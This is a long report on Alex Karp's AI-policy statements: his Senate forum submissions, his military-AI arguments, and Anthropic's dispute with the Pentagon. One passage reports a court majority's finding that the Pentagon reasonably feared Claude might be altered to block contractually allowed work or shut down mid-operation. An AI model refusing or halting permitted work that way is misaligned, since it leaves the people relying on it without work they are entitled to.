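# Alex Karp on AI policy: his forum appearances and major interviews

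## Who is Alex Karp, and where has he spoken about AI policy?

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, a US company that sells software for combining data and running AI models on it. He co-founded the company in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others. He speaks often and bluntly about whether governments should regulate AI, whether developers should pause, and how armies should use the technology. He is not an engineer. In *The leading light in Kyiv’s fight against war crimes*, a Daily Telegraph interview of 22 April 2023, Wright noted that Karp has a doctorate in German philosophy and met Thiel at Stanford University, where both disdained the law school and loved arguing about politics. Thiel thought Karp could explain the company's work in layman's terms. Karp was less sure, and has described himself as a "fluorescent praying mantis" who can put off clients.

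### What Palantir sells

The company grew out of an idea Thiel had after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he wondered whether the methods for catching fraud at PayPal, the payments firm he had co-founded, could also find terrorists. The Central Intelligence Agency's venture capital arm, In-Q-Tel, invested. By 2023, Wright reported, JP Morgan had used the software to spot rogue traders, Merck to develop drugs and Airbus to fix manufacturing problems, while Britain's National Health Service was using it to cut waiting lists. US immigration authorities were also customers. Palantir turns away countries it considers adversaries of the United States, including Russia and China.

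On a typical job, a small team of engineers first connects databases that the customer could not previously search together. Palantir then builds what it calls an Ontology on top of these databases. This is a map of the organisation that turns table rows into things the staff recognise, such as a patient, an aircraft part or a shipment, and includes the actions staff may take on each. AIP, the AI platform Palantir launched in April 2023, connects a large language model (an AI system that answers questions and carries out instructions in ordinary language) to that map. A hospital manager can then type a question and get an answer drawn from the hospital records they have permission to see.

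Palantir usually uses language models built by other companies, and The Information reported that it develops none of its own. Other companies pay to build the models and the data centres, which helps explain why Palantir's capital spending was only $22 million in the first half of 2026, while its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash.

That leaves Palantir in an awkward relationship with the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. Palantir needs good models to plug in, but it also wants to be the platform through which businesses and governments use them. Axios reported in *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* that OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly want the same position. For example, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes how the insurer AIG automates the underwriting of complex commercial insurance.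 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited that passage on an investor call in November 2026 and said that the entire workflow runs in AIP, according to the transcript that the Chinese financial site 金融界 published in *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

In 2026 Palantir began promoting an alternative to the labs' models under the name "sovereign AI". The phrase often means a country's ability to run AI without foreign suppliers, but Palantir applies it to any customer, public or private, that keeps control of its own data and models. The customer takes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and trains it further on the records of its own operations. On a call with investors, Palantir (2026) cited the defence manufacturer L3Harris, where a model tuned this way beat the frontier model it replaced in less than 48 hours and cut costs by 95 per cent. These results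 were preliminary, chosen by a vendor for investors, and limited to one company's tasks. They do show that Palantir hopes to make money by competing directly with the labs.

### Who pays, and which policies would help

Palantir's revenue was $2.313 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double that of a year earlier. Governments supplied $1.146 billion of it (49.5 per cent), based on 金融界's figures. The US government alone paid $953 million. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that sales to US businesses had exceeded US government sales for the first time, at $984 million, and that Palantir expected about $8.53 billion in revenue for the whole year.

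The US government still matters as much to Palantir, despite the overtaking. It paid the company $486 million in the same quarter of 2025. Fortune (2025) described this as almost half of Palantir's success, but it was closer to two-fifths of revenue. The share was still about two-fifths a year later because government sales had grown as fast as total revenue.

More military spending on AI would bring Palantir business most directly. In the third quarter of 2026 the US Army gave it the main contract to produce eight TITAN systems, mobile ground stations that collect sensor data for targeting. Some regulation would also help. Karp told Wright that his products are "crazy hard to abuse" because a customer can see how data has moved, who touched it and under what conditions. If a law obliged police forces, banks or hospitals to keep such an audit trail, some of them would buy from Palantir. Rules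 requiring organisations to keep sensitive data under their own control would have the same effect. Limits on open-weight models would hurt Palantir, since sovereign AI depends on them. Karp also complained in the same interview that the European Union's planned AI rules would make adoption there much slower than in Britain or the United States.

A pause, meaning a deliberate halt in developing more capable systems, is harder to place on this list. Palantir had strong reason to fear one in spring 2023. It was about to sell a new product built around language models that were still fairly weak, and The Information reported that its revenue grew only 13 per cent in the second quarter of that year. By November 2026 Sankar was telling investors that most of the economically valuable problems a language model can solve need frontier-level intelligence at most, and often less. If he is right, Palantir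 could sell software built on existing models for years, and a halt at the frontier labs might even weaken its rivals. Commercial interest therefore explains Karp's opposition to a pause better in 2023 than it does now.

Karp openly links his complaints to his products. In a CNBC interview on 1 July 2026, he attacked the frontier labs for charging too much and delivering too little. According to Roush (2026), in *El multimillonario de Palantir califica la industria de la IA*, he also told viewers that Palantir's recent deal with the chipmaker Nvidia was designed to ease those concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, argued that if Palantir has the "Marxist overtones" that Karp sees in it, the critique applies first to Palantir, as "the company that owns the pipes". This argument has some merit, because a customer that leaves a lab for its own tuned model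 still runs its daily work through Palantir's software.

### Maven and the March 2023 open letter

Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse battlefield data and find targets, comes up repeatedly in Karp's interviews. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, with the narrow task of developing software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. The military had far more of this footage than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. Karp has criticised Google for that decision ever since.

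Palantir now supplies Maven's main software. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and lets an officer send a chosen target to a unit that can strike it. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for this system in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. In November 2026, Sankar said Maven had more than 100,000 users across all the armed services, and he described a small computer meant to keep it working where troops have no network connection. US forces have since used Maven in war.

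The other is an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", released on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for advanced AI. Both supporters and critics often forget that the proposed pause did not cover existing systems or most AI research.

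Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. Wright gave an early count of 1,800 signatories; the total eventually passed 30,000. No major lab stopped. Karp shared some of the signatories' worries but rejected their remedy, arguing that the West has adversaries who would not stop.

### How good the records are

Karp speaks often, and the records of what he said range from full recordings to almost nothing. One of his most important appearances, at the AI Insight Forums, is also the least documented. Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held these nine meetings on AI legislation behind closed doors in 2023, and no public transcript exists. The only records are a written statement under Karp's name and what participants chose to tell reporters. The statement is good evidence of the position he wanted on file, but staff may have drafted it, and nobody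 could ask him what he meant.

Karp speaks off the cuff on live television, and anyone with the recording can check his words, but most people learn of these interviews second-hand. Axios summarised the 20-minute interview of 1 July mainly in paraphrase, with quotations of a few words each. Headlines distort his words more. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, reported a CNBC interview in which Karp predicted that full nationalization of AI companies, meaning government ownership, would become the mainstream position of the American left within two years. The headline ended with "Full nationalization is coming," which turned a forecast about opinion on the left into a forecast about what the government will do. Karp was recommending neither. That September, Tech Times UK, in *Palantir CEO Asks 'How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a Condom?'* (2026),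 led with a crude analogy from another live broadcast. Karp was discussing companies' worry that their private data ends up inside AI systems, which the quotation alone does not show.

Podcasts and stage events give Karp more time to develop an argument. But investors run several of them, and a host with money in technology companies has little reason to press Karp on regulation or his stake in it. On Palantir's earnings calls, financial analysts and shareholders ask the questions, mostly about growth.

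Many of the Karp quotations in circulation come from short clips and machine-written summaries, which are prone to error. The automated transcript of the November 2026 earnings call has "non-gap" for the accounting term "non-GAAP" and "Nematron" for Nvidia's Nemotron models. 24/7 Wall St., in *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026), attributed Karp's line that the "Sovereign AI moment is purpose-built for Palantir" to that call. But the article was timestamped 4:06pm and the call began at 5pm, so the line probably comes from the press release, which is prepared text, whereas a call is partly conversation.

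Hostile accounts need the same care as promotional ones. In *Alex Karp's post-election damage control*, Bellack (2026) mocked an interview that Karp gave to Politico after the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026. Bellack quoted Karp's boasts, including "I know more about being a progressive than almost anybody on the planet", and contrasted his claim to political balance with his two years of praise for the Trump administration. The contrast is fair, and readers can check the quotations against the full interview on YouTube. But Bellack chose them to ridicule Karp, so they are a poor guide to what else he said about policy. The setting was not neutral either, since Karp sat beside Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator who had just become a Palantir adviser.

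The table lists Karp’s main appearances by date, along with two related written texts. Where only the date of a news report is certain, the entry gives that date. The source for the CNBC interview of 2 November is Dina (2026), *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*.

| Date | Setting and interviewer | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2023 | Daily Telegraph, Ben Wright | The proposed pause, Ukraine, European regulation | Full text: Wright |
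| June 2023 | BBC Radio 4, *Today* programme | The proposed pause | Broadcast |
| July 2023 | New York Times, signed essay | AI weapons | Full text |
| September to December 2023 | AI Insight Forums, US Senate, closed meetings | AI legislation and national security | Written statement, no transcript |
| May 2024 | AI Expo for National Competitiveness, Washington, panel | Military AI | Video |
| December 2024 | Reagan National Defense Forum, California, panel | Deterrence and defence technology | Video |
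| 3 November 2025 | Palantir earnings call, financial analysts | Results and support for US forces | Audio; report by Fortune |
| December 2025 | DealBook Summit, New York, Andrew Ross Sorkin | Palantir's government work, surveillance | Video |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos, Larry Fink | AI and jobs, Europe's slow adoption | Video |
| March 2026 | American Dynamism Summit, Washington, hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | AI companies, the military and nationalization | Video, mostly seen in clips |
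| Reported 10 June 2026 | CNBC | Nationalization of AI companies | Report by Constantin |
| 1 July 2026 | CNBC, 20 minutes | Frontier labs' prices, customers' data | Reports by Axios and Roush |
| Reported 18 September 2026 | Live television | AI safety demands, company data | Report by Tech Times UK |
| 2 November 2026 | CNBC, Seema Mody | Palantir's results | Report by Dina |
| 2 November 2026 | Palantir earnings call, financial analysts | Results and sovereign AI | Audio and automated transcript: Palantir |
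| Between 4 and 13 November 2026 | Politico, Adam Wren, with Jon Tester | Karp's politics after the midterm elections | Video; commentary by Bellack |

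## What did he tell the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023?

Karp took part in the first AI Insight Forum, on 13 September 2023, and in the ninth and last, on 6 December. Almost nothing he said at the first is on record. For the ninth he submitted a written statement with five recommendations on military AI, several of which would have brought Palantir business.

### The first forum and the CNBC interview

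In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said he wanted the series to lay "a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass". He invited 22 speakers. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI drew most of the attention, but union and civil rights leaders also came. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, after which Schumer and the Republican senator Mike Rounds led a discussion. More than 60 senators attended, but they could not ask questions, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

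The organisers closed the meeting to the public and the press. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, said she did not understand why (Wyoming Public Media, 2023). Senator Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Before the meeting, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) listed Karp among the expected executives and reported complaints that the Senate was mainly consulting people who stood to profit from AI.

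No transcript of Karp's remarks exists, but spokespeople for Zuckerberg and Pichai gave reporters copies of the two men's remarks, according to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023).

Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked for a show of hands on whether the government should have a part in regulating AI, and that every hand went up, according to the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. By that account Karp raised his hand, but this committed him to very little. The participants disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who was also there, opposed the licences that some other companies wanted. Palantir had also just joined seven other companies in making voluntary promises to the White House, including thorough testing of AI systems before release. Schumer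 said such promises would not be enough, because companies that ignored them would drag down the rest.

Karp discussed the meeting on CNBC on 21 September, eight days later. Streetbeat's *Live On CNBC, Palantir Technologies CEO Alex Karp Weighs In* (2023) confirms the date. Eckert's *'Freak Show' Palantir CEO Alex Karp, Tesla CEO Elon Musk Share Concerns* (2023) reports that Karp called on technology companies to work with the government, asked for more investment in AI and said that Russia and China must not end up with better tools. He also expressed concern about the risks AI might pose to humanity.

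Musk, who shared that worry, had left the forum saying the industry needed "a referee". Karp's answer was more investment and closer ties between the industry and the state. But Eckert was writing briefly for investors, so Karp may have said more about limits on AI than his summary includes.

### The December statement

The ninth forum dealt with national security. Miller judged it perhaps the least balanced of the series. Of the 21 participants, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a trade union, while most of the others came from technology and defence companies or had held senior government posts. Karp, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended both this forum and the one in September. Schumer (2023) began *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* with competition with China and asked how the Pentagon could buy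 and maintain the most advanced AI systems.

That same morning, the senators had held their eighth forum, on long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", with different guests. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the leading signatories of the March letter calling for a pause. Nobody who had led that call was at Karp's session to answer what he wrote about a pause.

Karp opened his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) with three "truths": AI can greatly improve how people, businesses and states pursue their aims; without proper legal, ethical and regulatory standards, its dangers may outweigh its benefits; and if the United States and its allies do not lead in developing and governing AI, their adversaries will.

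He wrote that a pause would be unwise, because America's adversaries "do not share our reservations", and also impossible. He supported the first claim by pointing to rivals who were "relentless" in pursuing AI. For the second, he only asserted that the age of AI had arrived and there was no turning back. He did not say what kind of pause he meant. The pause proposed in the March letter would not have prevented the Pentagon from buying the kinds of software he went on to recommend.

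Karp's case rested partly on fear of China, but he also wrote that the United States should not let its rivals set its pace, and that AI would make American forces more effective whatever those rivals did. By that reasoning, he would have wanted the military to adopt AI quickly even if China had agreed to stop.

He then set out three general principles for developing and regulating AI. One was that people come first, so designers should build systems that help humans make decisions rather than replace them, "to the greatest extent possible". That phrase allows exceptions, but Karp did not say which ones he would accept.

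His next principle was that AI needs sound digital infrastructure. Karp argued that a model is only as good as the data and security systems around it, and that "AI alone decays rapidly". He recommended organising data into "interoperable ontologies". The technical point is reasonable, since a model that draws on outdated or disconnected records will give poor answers. His recommendation also closely describes Palantir's own software, in which the Ontology is a central layer.

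Karp's last principle was that each field should have its own AI rules. He argued that hospitals, banks and armies face different risks, so no single standard can suit them all. He allowed that general rules "may be a necessary component", but thought they would fall far short of what was needed. He wanted the people closest to each industry to have the means to create its standards. Those people could be specialist regulators, such as the agency that approves medicines, or the companies themselves. The difference matters a great deal in defence, where the people closest to the work are the Pentagon and its suppliers.

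### The five recommendations

Before making his requests, Karp listed what AI could do for the armed forces. It could translate between allies, speed up the review of classified documents so they could be shared sooner, spot unusual ship movements and predict when equipment would need repair. Language models would let staff query a database in plain English without learning to code. He also claimed better information on the battlefield could limit harm to civilians.

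His opening recommendation was to "reaffirm" human oversight of AI in national security, because lives are at stake and someone must be accountable. He didn't propose a law, agency or test to ensure that oversight. Matthew Biggs, president of a union that represents federal engineers, went further at the forum, saying that humans should be involved in every national security decision.

Karp was much more exact about money, and wanted the Pentagon to spend 1 per cent of its budget on AI. The president's 2024 budget request included $842 billion for the Pentagon, of which $1.8 billion, or about 0.2 per cent, was for AI. Karp's share would have been $8.42 billion, nearly five times as much. He did not explain why 1 per cent was the right share, or what the money should buy beyond "the most advanced forms of commercial software available". The $1.8 billion figure also depends on what the Pentagon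 counts as AI, since some of the software in aircraft, ships and intelligence systems may be budgeted under other headings.

Several other executives at the forum also urged the government to "make big bets on AI". Biggs objected that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money, which needed strict oversight.

He also asked Congress to pay for more testing in realistic conditions, citing the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which military commands try out ways of sharing data and using AI. Karp wanted the commands to have more money and authority to buy commercial AI and adapt it to their own regions. Such trials can expose faults that laboratory tests would not. But he did not say who should judge the results, or whether anyone outside the Pentagon and its suppliers should see them.

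Karp's most far-reaching proposal was that Congress require the Pentagon to buy commercial products whenever AI software was the core capability of a purchase and a commercial product was available. Earlier in the same paragraph, he had asked only that the Pentagon give "due consideration" to commercial products that were cheaper and quicker to obtain than government-developed software. He suggested that Congress could also require the Pentagon to buy software from companies whose main expertise is software, which would put them ahead of traditional makers of aircraft and missiles.

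Palantir would qualify under both conditions, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a key software provider to the Pentagon. Karp's reasons still have some force, because a software company can often supply a working first version at the start of a programme and improve it in use. Taxpayers would also avoid paying again for research that private investors had already funded. He said the savings could reach billions of dollars but showed no calculation.

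If commercial software is faster and cheaper, a fair comparison should favour it without a legal duty to buy it. The best argument for such a duty is that officials sometimes skip the comparison. In 2016, for example, Palantir sued the US Army for planning a new intelligence system without properly checking whether a commercial product would do, and won. It relied on an earlier version of the law that Karp cited in his statement. That law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Preference for commercial products and commercial services*, tells agencies to favour commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable".

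Under that wording, an official can refuse a product that would cost too much over its lifetime or tie the Pentagon to one supplier. Karp's version would remove much of that freedom. He did not say who would decide whether a suitable product was "available". Biggs, by contrast, wanted the government to keep its core capabilities in-house.

Finally, Karp asked for help for young defence companies. A start-up must pass long and expensive security checks before it can handle government data, and he suggested that established companies could bring newcomers in under their existing approvals. This would let more competitors into the market and also make them customers of companies like Palantir, which sells such a service under the name FedStart.

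### What the civil liberties groups wanted

At least one vendor was more demanding than Karp. Brandon Tseng, president of the drone company Shield AI, asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI (Tseng, 2023, *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*). Karp asked for no such exemption. He also did not object to the existing exemptions, which were the main concern of Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute.

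In *AI Insight Forum*, Patel (2023) pointed out that a 2022 law and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had largely left out the intelligence agencies and other national security systems. She wanted Congress to hold them to the same standards as the rest of the government. She argued that an independent body should check how their AI affects privacy and civil liberties, and that people harmed by its errors should have a way to challenge them.

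Her examples show why Karp's call for testing would not have satisfied her. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had tested how often its facial recognition system found a person who was in its database, but only in one scenario, and it had not tested how often the system picked out the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that there could be no false matches because the system only produced leads for agents to review. Government auditors rejected that reasoning. The agents made the final decision, as Karp recommended, but they did not know how reliable the system was.

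Patel wrote mostly about surveillance inside the United States, and Karp mostly about armed forces abroad, so they disagreed less directly than their conclusions suggest. But Palantir also sells to US immigration authorities, and Karp recommended no independent check on either kind of use. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller that enforceable safeguards had "barely taken shape" even as security agencies raced to deploy AI. *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security article by two participants, reported that the vast majority of the technology executives and former officials at the forum had called for rapid adoption.

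### What Congress did next

After the last forums, Rounds said the organisers had "five or six" bills in mind, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The four senators instead published a policy roadmap on 15 May 2024. Reactions were mostly critical, according to Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024).

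In their roadmap, the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. They named no figure for defence, saying only that funding should match the threats and opportunities. Like Karp, they wanted faster purchasing and a network linking the data of all the armed services. They also left much of the rule-making to committees responsible for particular fields, which suited his case for sector-specific regulation. But they wanted the Pentagon to build up its own AI capacity, and they did not propose requiring it to buy commercial software. In their chapter on national security, they did not take up Patel's request to end the exemptions.

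No broad AI law followed. According to Axios (2024), Schumer said in December 2024 that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the elections. Congress did pass a narrow law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, a problem the roadmap had raised. In the summer of 2026, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee was still looking for AI bills with a real chance of passing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

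The Pentagon also made little progress toward Karp's budget target at first. Its request for 2025 again included $1.8 billion for AI. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than 1 per cent of its budget, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles rather than the commercial software Karp had asked for.

His ideas on procurement came much closer to adoption. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan for "a first preference for commercial solutions" (White House, *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base*). That December Trump signed the annual defence act for 2026, which amended the law Karp had cited. Officials now need senior-level documentation before they choose a non-commercial supplier, according to *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025). The act also extends the preference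 to the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (the law firm Wiley, 2026). It permanently allows the Pentagon to buy software by subscription.

This is still weaker than what Karp proposed. Officials can choose a non-commercial product if they have good enough reasons, and the preference covers commercial goods in general rather than favoring software companies. It is also hard to credit him with the change, because many in the industry had wanted it, the Trump administration made it a priority, and both the House and the Senate had drafted their own reforms. The act does little about the security checks that hold back start-ups. It only directs the Pentagon to try to remove duplicate cybersecurity requirements, and Field noted that it does not guarantee the result.

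## What has he said about military AI?

Karp's requests to the Senate rested on a broader argument about war, which he had published in the New York Times that July. He thinks AI will shape world politics in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last, and that a country with a clear lead in AI can deter its enemies without fighting. He concludes that Western technology companies have a duty to help their governments build it. He has since repeated this argument, with some changes, in interviews, at conferences and in a book. The war on Iran in 2026 gave outsiders a first chance to check parts of it.

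### The nuclear comparison

In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared the language models of 2023 with the atomic physics of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer took charge of the laboratory that designed the bomb. In both cases, he wrote, people had to decide whether to keep developing a technology whose power they did not fully understand. He called fears about AI "not unjustified" and accepted that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous software brings risks. He still thought it would be a mistake to stop, because America's adversaries would continue.

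Karp took his argument about deterrence from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how states use threats. Schelling held that the power to hurt is bargaining power, because an opponent who expects to suffer badly in a fight will often settle to avoid it. Karp added that "hard power in this century will be built on software", so whoever has the best software for finding and hitting targets has the stronger bargaining position.

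He then criticised engineers who refuse to build military AI. He cited protests at Google over Project Maven and at Microsoft in 2019 over an Army contract, and complained that many engineers who shared the protesters' views were happy to optimise advertisements. Karp argued that they owed their fortunes to the country that protected them and had not met that obligation. Without naming Maven, he called it a critical system for planning special forces operations, which overstates what the project did in 2018.

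In this article, Karp also called for rules and technical barriers to limit how far AI programs can connect themselves to power grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. But he did not explain how such barriers would work for a targeting system, which has to connect to defence networks to be useful.

The history he chose supports him less well than he suggests. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939 because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. In the Cold War, deterrence depended less on one side's lead than on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A threat also works only on an opponent who knows about it. Each side knew roughly what the other had because satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot count software. Karp's best reply is probably that Russian commanders in Ukraine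 have had many chances to see what software-guided targeting can do.

The day after the article appeared, Meyer (2023) raised more practical doubts in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*. He wrote that China's progress in military AI might justify a closer union of industry and the armed forces, but that "the knockout evidence isn't public". He warned that companies tied to the US military could lose the trust of allies, and told readers to remember who profits. Karp had acknowledged in writing that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", but he considered its interests and the country's to be "fundamentally aligned", which his critics dispute.

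### The 2024 interview and the 22 points

In August 2024 Karp told Maureen Dowd of the New York Times that the United States would "very likely" fight China, Russia and Iran at the same time. According to Fortune, he concluded that the Pentagon should keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed. He said nuclear weapons deter less than they used to because the West is very unlikely to use them and its adversaries might. He described this as "technological parity but moral disparity" and thought it gave the other side "a huge advantage".

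This argument differs from the one of 2023, in which a technological lead kept the peace. Here the two sides are evenly matched, and the one with fewer scruples has the advantage. On this view, autonomous drones would help the West because its leaders would be willing to use them. That may be right, but the same willingness also makes leaders more likely to start a war.

Karp told Dowd that "you scare the crap out of your adversaries", a line that Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers* quoted as the core of his foreign policy. Frightened adversaries may back down or arm faster. The Nation (2025) made a related objection to *The Technological Republic*, Karp's 2025 book with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, saying it supported "a new global technological arms race". Karp would probably not dispute this, since he wrote in 2023 that an arms race "has begun".

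In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X, where it drew 32 million views (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). Much of the summary repeats the 2023 article, including the claim that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates". Palantir went further than the article by declaring that the atomic age is ending and that an era of deterrence built on AI will replace it, even though nine countries still have nuclear weapons and several are adding to them.

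The summary also calls for universal national service, so that the country would "only fight the next war if everyone shares in the risk and the cost". Karp had already told Dowd he was "pro draft", because the middle and working classes do most of the fighting. Fortune noted that Palantir, which now backs conscription, paid no federal taxes and held a $10 billion Army contract. But a draft would not obviously benefit Palantir, and it might even make wars harder to start, since more voters would have children fighting in them.

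Most of the outrage concerned other points, especially the claim that some cultures are "regressive and harmful". DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Greece's former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, who wrote "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!", and the political scientist Cas Mudde, who called the post "technofascism" and urged Europe to stop working with the company. The Guardian's *Palantir manifesto described as ‘ramblings of a supervillain’ amid UK contract fears* (2026) reports that British members of parliament, worried about Palantir's public contracts, compared the post to "the ramblings of a supervillain". None of these criticisms answers the argument about weapons, though Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, came closer when he pointed out that Palantir's revenue depends on the politics it was advocating.

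### The Hague and Davos

On conference stages, Karp has drawn more on the example of Ukraine than on nuclear history. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, he told anyone who did not support Palantir's work for the US military, "Don't work here", DefenseScoop's *Palantir CEO to those who don’t support U.S. military work* reported.

The following month he spoke in The Hague at the first international summit on military AI, which 50 countries attended. He said that before the war in Ukraine, AI in war had been a subject for scholarly debates about ethics. Now a country's ability to find and use the right technology would "determine what happens on the battlefield", and China and Russia understood this completely. *AI and the military* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that he urged governments to look at how much of their defence budgets went to AI, ten months before he asked the Senate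 for 1 per cent. Earlier in the month of the summit, he had said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He was describing a product his own company sells, during a war, and outsiders have little means of checking the claim.

He also said that companies like his should be able to explain and verify how customers have used their technology, according to a summary of Reuters' coverage reposted in 6do.world's *乌克兰战争:军事人工智能的紧迫性*. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, challenged the industry's optimism from the same stage. She said that wars are full of bias and that developers were "creating a technology that can encode biases". A record of how an army used the software would not remove such a bias, though it might help investigators find it.

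At Davos in January 2026, Karp told Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, that AI "bolsters civil liberties". According to Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'* (2026), he was talking about hospitals, where software can show whether a patient was accepted or rejected for economic reasons or because of their background. Karp makes the same argument for Palantir's military products, that a detailed record protects people, though it does so only if someone outside the organisation can read it.

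### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Karp believes technology companies should help the military, and by early 2026 Anthropic was already doing so, but on conditions. It had offered its Claude models to the Pentagon through Palantir since 2024 and signed its own $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. He refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

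He justified the limit on surveillance by saying that the law has not kept up. The US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a picture of everyone's life, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent this.

Amodei was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are too unreliable to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wrote that military decisions belong to the government and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

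The Pentagon wanted Claude for "any lawful use", with the safeguards in both areas removed. It proposed new contract language in February, but Anthropic replied that this had "made virtually no progress" on either point, Fortune reported. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, and also to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

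President Trump then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

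Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and wreck an operation. It found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that its contracts allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

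Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

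### Where Karp stood

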